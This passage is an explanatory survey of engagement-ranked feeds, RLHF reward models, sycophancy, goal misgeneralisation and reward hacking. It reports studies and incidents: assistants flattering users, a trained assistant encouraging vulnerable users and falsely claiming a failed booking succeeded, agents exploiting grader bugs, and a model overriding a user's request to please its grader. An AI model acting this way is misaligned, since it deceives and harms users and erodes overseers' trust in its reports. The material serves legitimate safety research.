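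The mismatch seems to come from replies. People mostly liked and reposted posts they agreed with, but often replied to posts they didn't. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). If the rest were likes and reposts, the 2023 weights would still give replies between half and two thirds of the points. Nobody outside X knows which weights it used in September and October 2024, when the researchers collected the feeds.

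The study was observational, so it can't show that replying caused the mismatch. Democrats may have seen more of it than Republicans because they replied more to posts they disliked, or because X had more right-wing content, a possibility Epstein also mentions. The tilt that Gauthier and colleagues measured a year earlier would produce some mismatch for Democrats even if they never replied.

More direct evidence about replies came from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who responded to the study by saying that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait (posts meant to provoke anger) and that the company had known this. In July 2026, X multiplied the weight of predicted replies by fifteen when the post came from a friend. Bier said this cut ragebait about tenfold, but X has not published measurements to support that figure. If he is right, the feed that Epstein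 and colleagues studied had considerably more ragebait than the present one.

### What the feeds do to their readers

To measure how the feed affects people, Milli and colleagues asked readers how each political tweet made them feel about the two sides. Tweets chosen by the ranker made readers feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents and 0.08 better about their own side. They also made readers angrier, sadder, more anxious and happier, although the researchers had expected only happiness to increase. Readers reported these reactions within minutes of reading each tweet, and the effects could fade by the next day.

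The Bluesky experiment followed people for longer. Those with the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile towards political opponents, and were less accurate at judging what others considered acceptable. Unexpectedly, they underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. Their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly.

To test whether the feed changes political opinions, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed before the experiment, switching to the algorithmic feed moved opinions in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. For example, 25.2 per cent of those who switched considered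 the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed. The researchers compared people by assigned feed, and about 15 per cent said they had not mostly kept to theirs, so the effect on those who did may be slightly larger.

Switching the algorithm on had no significant effect on which party people supported or on affective polarisation (how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than the other). These estimates were precise, so a large effect over seven weeks is unlikely. So a feed can change some of its readers' opinions without making them dislike the other party more.

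Among the 3,759 people who had started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off changed none of these opinions. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election also found no effect on political attitudes when it replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow partly explain such results. People who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists, and their chronological feeds ended up with 9 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Anyone who later turns the algorithm off will keep seeing posts from the accounts it led them to follow.

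The explanation is plausible but not certain, because the people who had chosen the chronological feed may have been easier to influence for some other reason. They were older and more educated on average. The researchers adjusted for such differences but couldn't adjust for personality. The shift in opinion also seems to have occurred mostly among Republicans and independents.

Finding no effect on polarisation doesn't show that hostile posts are harmless. Gauthier and colleagues cite another experiment on X in which researchers moved posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down the feed, which affected affective polarisation. That experiment deliberately changed the ranking of one kind of content, whereas X's algorithm changes the ranking of many kinds at once.

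Another limitation of all these experiments is that they change the feeds of only a few thousand people while millions of others continue to write posts for the ranker. If writers have already learned to provoke, a chronological feed will contain provocative posts too, and comparing it with a ranked feed will understate ranking's effect on the whole platform.

### Do clicks or stated wishes show what people want?

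Companies that rank by engagement rely on what economists call revealed preference, the idea that people's actions show what they want. The case for this is reasonable. A survey answer takes little effort and may flatter the person giving it, while reading a post takes up their time. Twitter's experiments found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. Engagement data are also plentiful, whereas surveys are expensive and most people never fill them in.

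Critics reply that much engagement is automatic. Somebody who slows down to look at a car crash hasn't asked for more crashes, and an angry reply may be an attempt to make something go away. These critics consider stated preference, or what people say they want when they stop to think, the better guide. Even a quick rating, such as the thumbs-up that developers use to train chat assistants, is ambiguous.

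The amount of emotional content in a feed can't show which of these views is right. Milli and colleagues point out that people may prefer the more emotional posts from the accounts they follow, but have no setting to say so. Similarly, after many people suspected that YouTube's recommendations led viewers to extreme channels, research found that viewers often arrived through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests that at least some of them were looking for such videos.

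The researchers therefore asked users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Overall, users preferred the ranker's tweets, but only by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological feed by 0.18 standard deviations. So the ranker probably did better than the chronological feed on other subjects, and its failure to match what users said they wanted was concentrated in politics, where people often reply because they disagree.

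This is evidence against treating every action as a sign of what someone wants, but it doesn't show that the survey answers are correct. People may tell a researcher that they want less political anger because that sounds better, and still be bored without it. A third measure would help, such as whether people are glad afterwards that they spent the time. The Bluesky experiment comes closest to measuring this. After the election, users of the feed that limited toxic posts reported enjoying the platform more than users of the engagement feed did.

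### The cost of ranking by what people say

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on users' stated preferences. From the roughly twenty tweets that each user had rated, they kept the ten that the user most wanted to see. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed, but almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents. Hostility fell towards the user's own side but not towards the other side.

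Some of that drawback may be avoidable. Users could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no", so many tweets were tied. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, instead of at random, the feed satisfied stated wishes equally well, contained far less divisive content, and no longer strengthened the echo chamber. They had only twenty tweets to choose from, half of them already picked for engagement, so the result only hints at what a platform could do with millions. The simulation also can't show whether people would use such a feed as much.

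Another approach asks people about their values instead of about single posts. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao et al., 2026), a language model labels how strongly each post expresses each of the 19 values that Epstein and colleagues used. Users give each value a positive or negative weight, and the system combines the weights and labels into a score, much as an engagement ranker does with actions. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, participants could distinguish between X's own feed and the one based on their values, although this became harder when they adjusted several values at once.

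The value-based and engagement-based feeds ordered posts very differently. Across 188 feeds, the average Kendall's $\tau$ between the two orderings was 0.06. This statistic is 1 if two rankings put every pair of posts in the same order and 0 if they agree on half the pairs, so the orderings agreed on about 53 per cent of pairs on average. This result doesn't show that people would be better off with a feed ordered by their values. Epstein, who worked on both studies, told 404 Media that he found the prospect of "value echo chambers" scary, although he guessed that many people do care about seeing a variety of views.

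Milli and colleagues do not propose abandoning engagement. They describe an earlier method that counts passive engagement only to the extent that it agrees with what users say they want, so that a few survey answers help interpret many clicks. Large platforms have begun to ask users more directly what they want. Meta announced in *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) that Facebook users can now write what they want to see more or less of, and that a language model will combine this with thousands of signals from their behaviour. The announcement doesn't explain how the ranker handles conflicts between requests and behaviour, such as when someone asks for fewer political arguments but keeps replying to them.

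## What does an assistant trained on approval learn to say?

A chat assistant writes its own answers, while a feed can only choose among posts that people have already written. Training an assistant on people's reactions can therefore change what it tells them. Developers usually train an assistant on examples of good answers before training it with rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), those rewards come from people's judgements.

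### From choices to scores

People can't judge every answer a model tries during training, so developers train a reward model to predict their judgements. They show raters a question $x$ with two answers, $y$ and $y'$, and record which answer each rater prefers. The reward model gives every answer a score $r$, and a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first answer:

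$$P(y\succ y'\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the probability of choosing either one is 50 per cent. A lead of one point raises the probability of choosing the higher-scoring answer to 73 per cent, and a lead of two points raises it to 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each choice is the logistic loss from the discussion of gradient starvation, with the chosen answer's lead as the margin. A reward model may therefore also learn easy features at the expense of harder ones.

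The reward model then takes the raters' place and scores the assistant's answers during training. To keep the assistant $\pi$ from drifting too far from the starting model $\pi_0$, developers usually subtract a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x))$ over the new model's answers. It is zero when the two models give every answer with the same probability. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the exact solution to this problem to show how training can magnify a bias:

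$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's false claim 20 per cent of the time, and raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction 60 per cent of the time. The reward model will score agreement $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$ points higher. If all agreeing answers get the same score, and all corrections get the same lower score, training with a penalty weight of $\lambda=1$ raises the rate of agreement to 27 per cent. Weaker penalties raise it to 65 per cent at $\lambda=0.2$ and 94 per cent at $\lambda=0.1$. Raters who only slightly prefer agreement can therefore produce an assistant that nearly always agrees.

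### How length, lists and jargon enter the score

A reward model can learn to favour lists without anyone programming it to. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset that developers use to train many reward models. When only one of the two answers contained a list, raters chose it 65.5 per cent of the time; when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4 per cent of the time. A reward model that scored answers only on whether they contained a list would fit the first figure by scoring the answer with a list 0.64 points higher. The raters may have chosen those answers because they were better organised or more complete, but the dataset doesn't include their reasons.

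To isolate each feature, the researchers had a language model rewrite answers so that the two versions differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or flattery. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. Overall, the automated judges disagreed with the majority of the three people 39.4 per cent of the time. Reward models disagreed with people more than half the time on vagueness and jargon, and least often on lists, which people liked too. On average, the exaggerated features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and positively with a reward model's choices (0.36), so the reward model had learned to favour features that people, if anything, mildly disliked.

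Some of the bias comes from how people rate. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. It acknowledges that some visitors may vote based on length, tone or formatting without reading both answers carefully. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, training can also exploit an authoritative tone, because it regularly wins raters' approval. Bharadwaj and colleagues point out that vague answers have a different advantage because they are harder to prove wrong.

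### Over-optimisation

A reward model with such flaws can still improve an assistant for a while. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured when the improvement stops. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its score as the true one. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons it had labelled, then trained assistants to score highly on the smaller models. As an assistant moved further from its starting point, the smaller model's score kept rising, but the true score rose and then fell.

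If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true score under reinforcement learning approximately followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects the initial improvement, and $\beta$ reflects how strongly further training undoes it. The starting model scores zero. With illustrative values of $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.2$, the true score peaks where $\log d=\alpha/\beta-1=2$, or $d\approx7.4$.

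| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 1.14 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 1.48 |
| 15 | 225 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 625 | −1.09 |

By the last row, the assistant is worse than it was before this training, but someone watching only the smaller model's score would think it had steadily improved.

Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mostly because training leads the assistant to write answers unlike any the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the reward model's data, the reward model may score a very long answer highly even when the extra length adds nothing. In other experiments, they had seen assistants write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

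They also tested a simpler method called best-of-$n$, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the small reward model and 0.48 on the large one, whose score was treated as the true score. The best of 100 was an answer about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the small model but had a true score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, with a true score of 0.55. The large model scored the pothole higher than the sponge, so even the "true" score is only a stand-in for human judgement.

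The KL penalty didn't raise the true score that an assistant could reach at a given distance. It worked much like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. More comparisons did help, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, find that the achievable improvement grows roughly with

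$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the limit on the KL divergence. When data are the bottleneck, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million increases the improvement by only about 41 per cent. Developers should therefore let the assistant move further from its starting point only in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data.

Some newer methods train the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods have the same problem and that correcting for length did not fix it.

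### When raters prefer agreement

In the experiments that replace the raters with a stand-in, the stand-in's choices are correct by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out another gap, between what raters choose and what people want. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters can't close that gap, because a reward model trained on more of their choices will reproduce their bias more accurately.

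Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models for a bias towards sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a user's false belief. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with the reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Optimising for approval, by choosing the highest-scoring answer from more and more candidates, then made the assistant agree with the user's mistake more often on those questions and less often on the others.

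Raters might favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. They haven't tested this, but a thumbs-up button in a chat window collects that kind of rating.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together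 they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer two points above the honest one. If the thumbs signal has 10 per cent of the weight and the main signal has the rest, the honest answer leads by $0.9-0.2=0.7$ points. If the thumbs signal has 40 per cent, the flattering answer leads by $0.8-0.6=0.2$ points.

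The results of OpenAI's usual pre-release tests looked good, but none of the tests specifically tracked sycophancy. The company also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials rely on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so they tend to favour a model that has learned to please. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' response, and later described this as the wrong call.

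The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation, and the next day it began restoring the previous version of the model. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good, and to give hands-on testing more weight, and it planned to let volunteers try some models before release. In a shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

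OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Neither account describes an experiment that removed one change at a time, so it remains uncertain how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

### Targeting the users who reward it

A few months before that update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on ratings could produce much worse behaviour. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small assistant that already had safety training, on ratings from language models playing the users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as drugs or violence, and some rated it higher when it encouraged them. Even when only 2 per cent of users responded this way, the assistant learned to identify them from clues about their character in the conversation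 and encourage them, while giving the rest appropriate advice.

This selective behaviour earns more approval than treating everyone alike, because the assistant would lose the approval of the other 98 per cent if it encouraged everybody and of the 2 per cent if it encouraged nobody. It is also hard to notice. A random sample of 50 conversations has about a 36 per cent chance of including none of the targeted users. When these users made up 2 per cent of those in training, the assistant scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

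In another setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the assistant began to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. In the therapy setting, adding conventional safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up 75 per cent of the data.

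The users were simulated and may have been easier to exploit than real people. Paid raters should also be harder to target, because the assistant usually knows nothing about them. But the result requires only a small group of users who reward harmful answers and give some sign of who they are.

### How often do assistants flatter, and do people prefer it?

The clearest evidence from real users concerns personal advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that eleven assistants affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the assistants said the writer was not in the wrong in 51 per cent of cases. These assistants were available in 2025, and Anthropic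 and Google have since described newer models as less sycophantic.

The researchers also asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant. Some talked to an assistant set up to endorse users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and the others talked to one that endorsed them less often. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the more endorsing assistant were 1.04 points more convinced that they were in the right and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. But they also rated its answers 9 per cent higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Training on those ratings would therefore favour the more endorsing version.

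People don't prefer every kind of flattery. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, human judges chose the version with added flattery only about half the time. Those judges were comparing answers to other people's questions, and their lack of personal involvement may be part of the reason. It can't fully explain the result, because in a study by Cheng and colleagues, 804 people who read about someone else's conflict and imagined themselves in it still rated endorsement higher.

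Shapira and colleagues suggest that feedback from AI models guided by explicit rules could avoid copying raters' biases. Whether it does depends on the models, which may be biased themselves. The three commercial models that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges chose the flattering version in roughly 75 to 85 per cent of pairs, far more often than people did.

### Telling flattery from courtesy

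Agreeing with people is sometimes appropriate. The user may be right, or may want comfort after a bad day rather than an assessment. An assistant that contradicted people to prove its independence would be no better than one that flattered them.

For factual questions, researchers can separate these cases by asking the same question with and without the user's opinion. If an assistant answers the neutral question correctly but gives a wrong answer after the user suggests it, the suggestion probably caused the mistake. Shapira and colleagues also exclude agreement with true beliefs from the definition they use, and they don't count politeness against an assistant that corrects the user's error.

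Personal advice rarely has a correct answer, so Cheng and colleagues counted only explicit endorsement of what the user had done. Sympathy alone did not count. In the experiment with imagined conflicts, they varied the assistant's tone separately from its verdict, so that some answers sounded human and others machine-like. Endorsement made people more certain that they were right with either tone, which suggests that the harm does not come from a warm manner.

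The comparison with people has its own bias. The human answers came from popular Reddit comments and professional advice columnists, and Cheng and colleagues say these probably reflect American norms. They don't claim that an assistant should always side with the crowd, which may have been too harsh. Their figures can show that assistants endorse people's actions unusually often, but in a single conversation about a family quarrel, the user and the developer may both be unable to tell whether the assistant was flattering the user or giving a fair opinion.

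## When does an agent pursue something other than the goal it was rewarded for?

An agent is a model that takes a series of actions, such as moves in a game or commands on a computer, each of which can affect what happens next. If raters prefer flattery, an assistant earns more reward by flattering people, because the reward itself is flawed. But an agent can also learn to pursue the wrong thing when every reward it received was correct. The best-known example comes from a simple video game.

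### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, enough variety to stop them from memorising a sequence of jumps. Agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin stood at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

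The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, running right had always earned as much reward as going for the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn. The coin had some influence, since the agents missed it less often than they would have if it had been invisible.

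The training levels varied in many ways, but never in the coin's position. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of them, the agents became much better at going for it. An agent that always runs right would lose at most 2 per cent of the available reward across all the levels, so even a small difference in reward can change what an agent learns. A maze game, in which agents had learned to find cheese in the top right corner, needed more variety. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner, the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

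"Run right" is only a guess about what the CoinRun agents learned, because they might have been heading for the wall. To check, the researchers made the wall passable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Each agent had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which predicted future reward and helped to train the actor. The critic predicted the most reward just before the wall, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference to its predictions. The actor and the critic had therefore learned different proxies from the same rewards.

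### What counts as pursuing the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation. They define it as a case where an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward. If the agent instead gets stuck or falls into a pit, its capabilities have failed to generalise.

To make "appears to optimise" precise, they compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes. It may have been pursuing some reward $R$, or it may have been what they call a device, a fixed rule $d$ that turns each observation into a move without aiming at anything:

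$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

The weights $\eta$ express how plausible each reward or rule was beforehand. An agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is on average larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$.

The researchers tried this on a 20-by-20 grid. For paths that led efficiently to where the goal used to be, they calculated a probability of over 99.9 per cent that the agent was pursuing something. For a memorised route that broke down when the starting point moved, the probability was about 7 per cent. However, the researchers had written the rules that produced these paths, and the calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments, so we can't use it to tell whether a language model has goals.

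*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a broader definition that applies to any learning system. The model's behaviour must be consistent with a goal, but the model need not contain a representation of one. The model must also be able to do the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little tuning, because otherwise its failure could be plain incompetence.

In one example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each episode. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then substituted a bot that visited them in the wrong order. The agent followed this bot too and was penalised repeatedly, although it could observe each penalty and could have tried another order. Standing still or wandering at random would usually have scored zero or one, so the agent's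 skill at getting around obstacles made the outcome worse.

### Outer and inner alignment

Researchers often describe these failures using two terms from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors. Outer alignment is the match between the objective and what the designers want. Inner alignment is the match between the objective and the goal the model learns from it. The claw that only seemed to grasp the ball was a failure of outer alignment, because the supervisors rewarded the wrong behaviour. CoinRun was a failure of inner alignment, because the reward was correct but the agent learned a different goal.

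The distinction affects what developers can detect. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent with a flawed reward still scores highly while it misbehaves, whereas an agent that has misgeneralised its goal scores poorly on the reward it was trained on. Developers who kept counting coins after release would soon notice the CoinRun problem, but they would not discover the problem with the claw by continuing to ask the same supervisors.

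Hubinger and his co-authors were mainly concerned with a model that learns to do its own optimising, for example by comparing plans and choosing the one that best serves an internal goal. Such a model could be very good at finding new ways to achieve a goal its designers never intended. A common analogy is human evolution, which selected for having descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. These are easier to pursue than a distant count of descendants, and they provide feedback more often. But running right doesn't require planning, and Langosco and colleagues say their experiments do not demonstrate this kind of learned optimiser.

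### A label that sets off a web search

Language-model agents can call tools, such as a web search or a program that runs Python code. They often learn when to do so from a reward that depends only on the final answer. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could learn to call a tool in response to an irrelevant cue in the question.

Researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 500 factual questions, where searching the web helps, and 500 mathematics questions, where running code helps. In each training run, they added one of three cues to all the factual questions: a label that looked like an entry in a web index, a tag with the word "reference", or an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. They then asked the trained agent new mathematics questions with and without the cue, so any difference in how often it searched came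 from the cue.

| Cue | Search rate on advanced mathematics, with and without the cue | Search rate on school mathematics, with and without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 22.6% and 2.7% | 40.1% and 0.9% |
| "Reference" tag | 9.5% and 1.8% | 21.3% and 1.2% |
| Answer-format instruction | 23.4% and 1.7% | 9.5% and 0.0% |

For agents trained without any cues, adding one to a question never raised the search rate by more than 1.8 points.

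A developer who looked only at the answers could easily miss this. On school mathematics, the web-index label raised the search rate by 39 points but lowered accuracy by just 1.4 points, since an agent can search, ignore the results and still solve the problem. The answer-format instruction lowered accuracy more, from 93.4 to 81.6 per cent on the same questions.

The effect didn't appear with every tool. When the researchers added programming cues, such as a code notebook's header, to the mathematics questions, the agents made few extra Python calls on factual questions. Yang and colleagues think this is because the agents never got better at the mathematics. Their accuracy rose from about 45 to 75 per cent on factual questions during training, but stayed between 45 and 50 per cent on mathematics. If this explanation is right, an agent becomes more vulnerable to such shortcuts as it gets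 better at using a tool. The cue's meaning also seems to matter, because programming cues on the factual questions raised the search rate on mathematics by at most 3.5 points. But Yang and colleagues' explanation rests on comparing two tools, with one small model and one training run for each condition, so some other difference between the tools could be responsible.

The researchers also varied how reliably the answer-format cue indicated a factual question. When 80 per cent of the questions with the cue were factual, the cue still raised the search rate on advanced mathematics by 11.7 points. At 70 per cent the effect vanished. The effect therefore survived 20 per cent exceptions, whereas exceptions in only 2 per cent of levels made a large difference in CoinRun. This is likely because an agent that misses the coin loses its reward, while one that searches needlessly usually loses nothing.

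Yang and colleagues therefore changed the reward to make a pointless search expensive. A second language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and the agent lost half a point for each one that wasn't:

$$r=r_{\text{task}}-0.5\,n_{\text{unnecessary}}$$

A correct answer after one unnecessary search now earned 0.5 instead of 1. The search rate on mathematics questions fell to 0.3 per cent or less with every cue. Accuracy on questions with the cue was also higher than without the penalty. These results cover only mathematics, so they don't show whether the agent still searched when it needed to. The change also added another grader, whose mistakes the agent might learn to exploit.

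### How often agents exploit their graders

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grader without doing the intended task. Agents that write and run code have many opportunities for it, because they may be able to access the program that grades them. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests agents on tasks in which they could skip a verification step, work out the answer from stray information near the task, or tamper with functions that affect their evaluation.

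Some of this behaviour occurs even when the model understands the task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in the scoring code to get impossibly high scores. When testers asked about such strategies, the models disavowed them and showed that they knew users wouldn't want them. The most serious known incident came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #79*, 2026).

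Cheating rates now vary widely between models. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of 20 models. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from Gray Swan's page with others that the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg took from the tracker.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
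|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The order of the best models is uncertain. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, but chance can't plausibly explain the difference between that model and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The developer alone is not a good guide, since two of Google's models are almost 55 points apart.

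Gray Swan's idea of cheating also seems to be broader than fooling a scorer. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a file that another team was still using. The agent may have been careless rather than trying to exploit a grader. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* found that the behaviour of OpenAI and Anthropic models in four scenarios depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. A model may also behave better because it notices that it is being tested. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing models on the same scenarios than for predicting how often a model will cheat in a real workplace.

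### Reward hacking without reward-seeking

A high rate of cheating doesn't show why a model cheats. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, give the example of a model that always marks difficult software tests to be skipped. It may have learned this as a narrow trick, without representing a grader at all. They use the term "reward-seeking" only for a model that represents its grader and chooses its behaviour according to what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model will therefore work honestly as long as it believes the grader rewards honest work.

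In the clearest example, a user asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained some apparently stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. A model from late in a training run worked out that it should give an even number and answered 4, disregarding the user's request.

A model can act on a belief about its grader without writing that belief down, so some developers look inside the model instead of relying on its written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes. But a model can be aware of a grader and still ignore what the grader rewards. To measure reward-seeking, researchers have to change the model's belief about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

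### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, used further training rather than the prompt to tell a model what its grader rewards, because capable models may suspect that a claim in the prompt is false. They wrote large numbers of documents in the style of academic papers, news articles and textbooks, all of which treated an invented fact as true, and trained the model on them.

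They began with a harmless choice of programming style. In Python, a programmer can often build a list either with a for-loop or with a compact expression called a list comprehension. One copy of the model learned from documents implying that the grader rewards comprehensions and the developer prefers loops. A second copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies the same coding tasks and counted how often each used comprehensions. If $f$ is the use of comprehensions, $G$ the grader's preference and $D$ the developer's, the measure is

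$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

where $\neg f$ means the use of loops. Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions 70 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent. The gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. If the copies followed the developer instead, the rates would be reversed and the gap would be −40.

The experiment needs two copies of the model because a single copy might use more comprehensions just from having read so much about them. That would affect both copies, so subtracting one copy's result from the other's cancels it out. A copy might also assume that the developer wants whatever the grader rewards, so the documents describe the developer and the grader as wanting different things. The researchers repeated the experiment with users in place of the developer, and with a fictional EU regulation as a control.

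The researchers applied the method to several saved versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a reinforcement-learning run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run. When the documents put two other authorities in conflict, such as users and the developer, the corresponding gap stayed small and changed much less. Training had therefore made the model more sensitive to graders specifically, rather than to authority in general.

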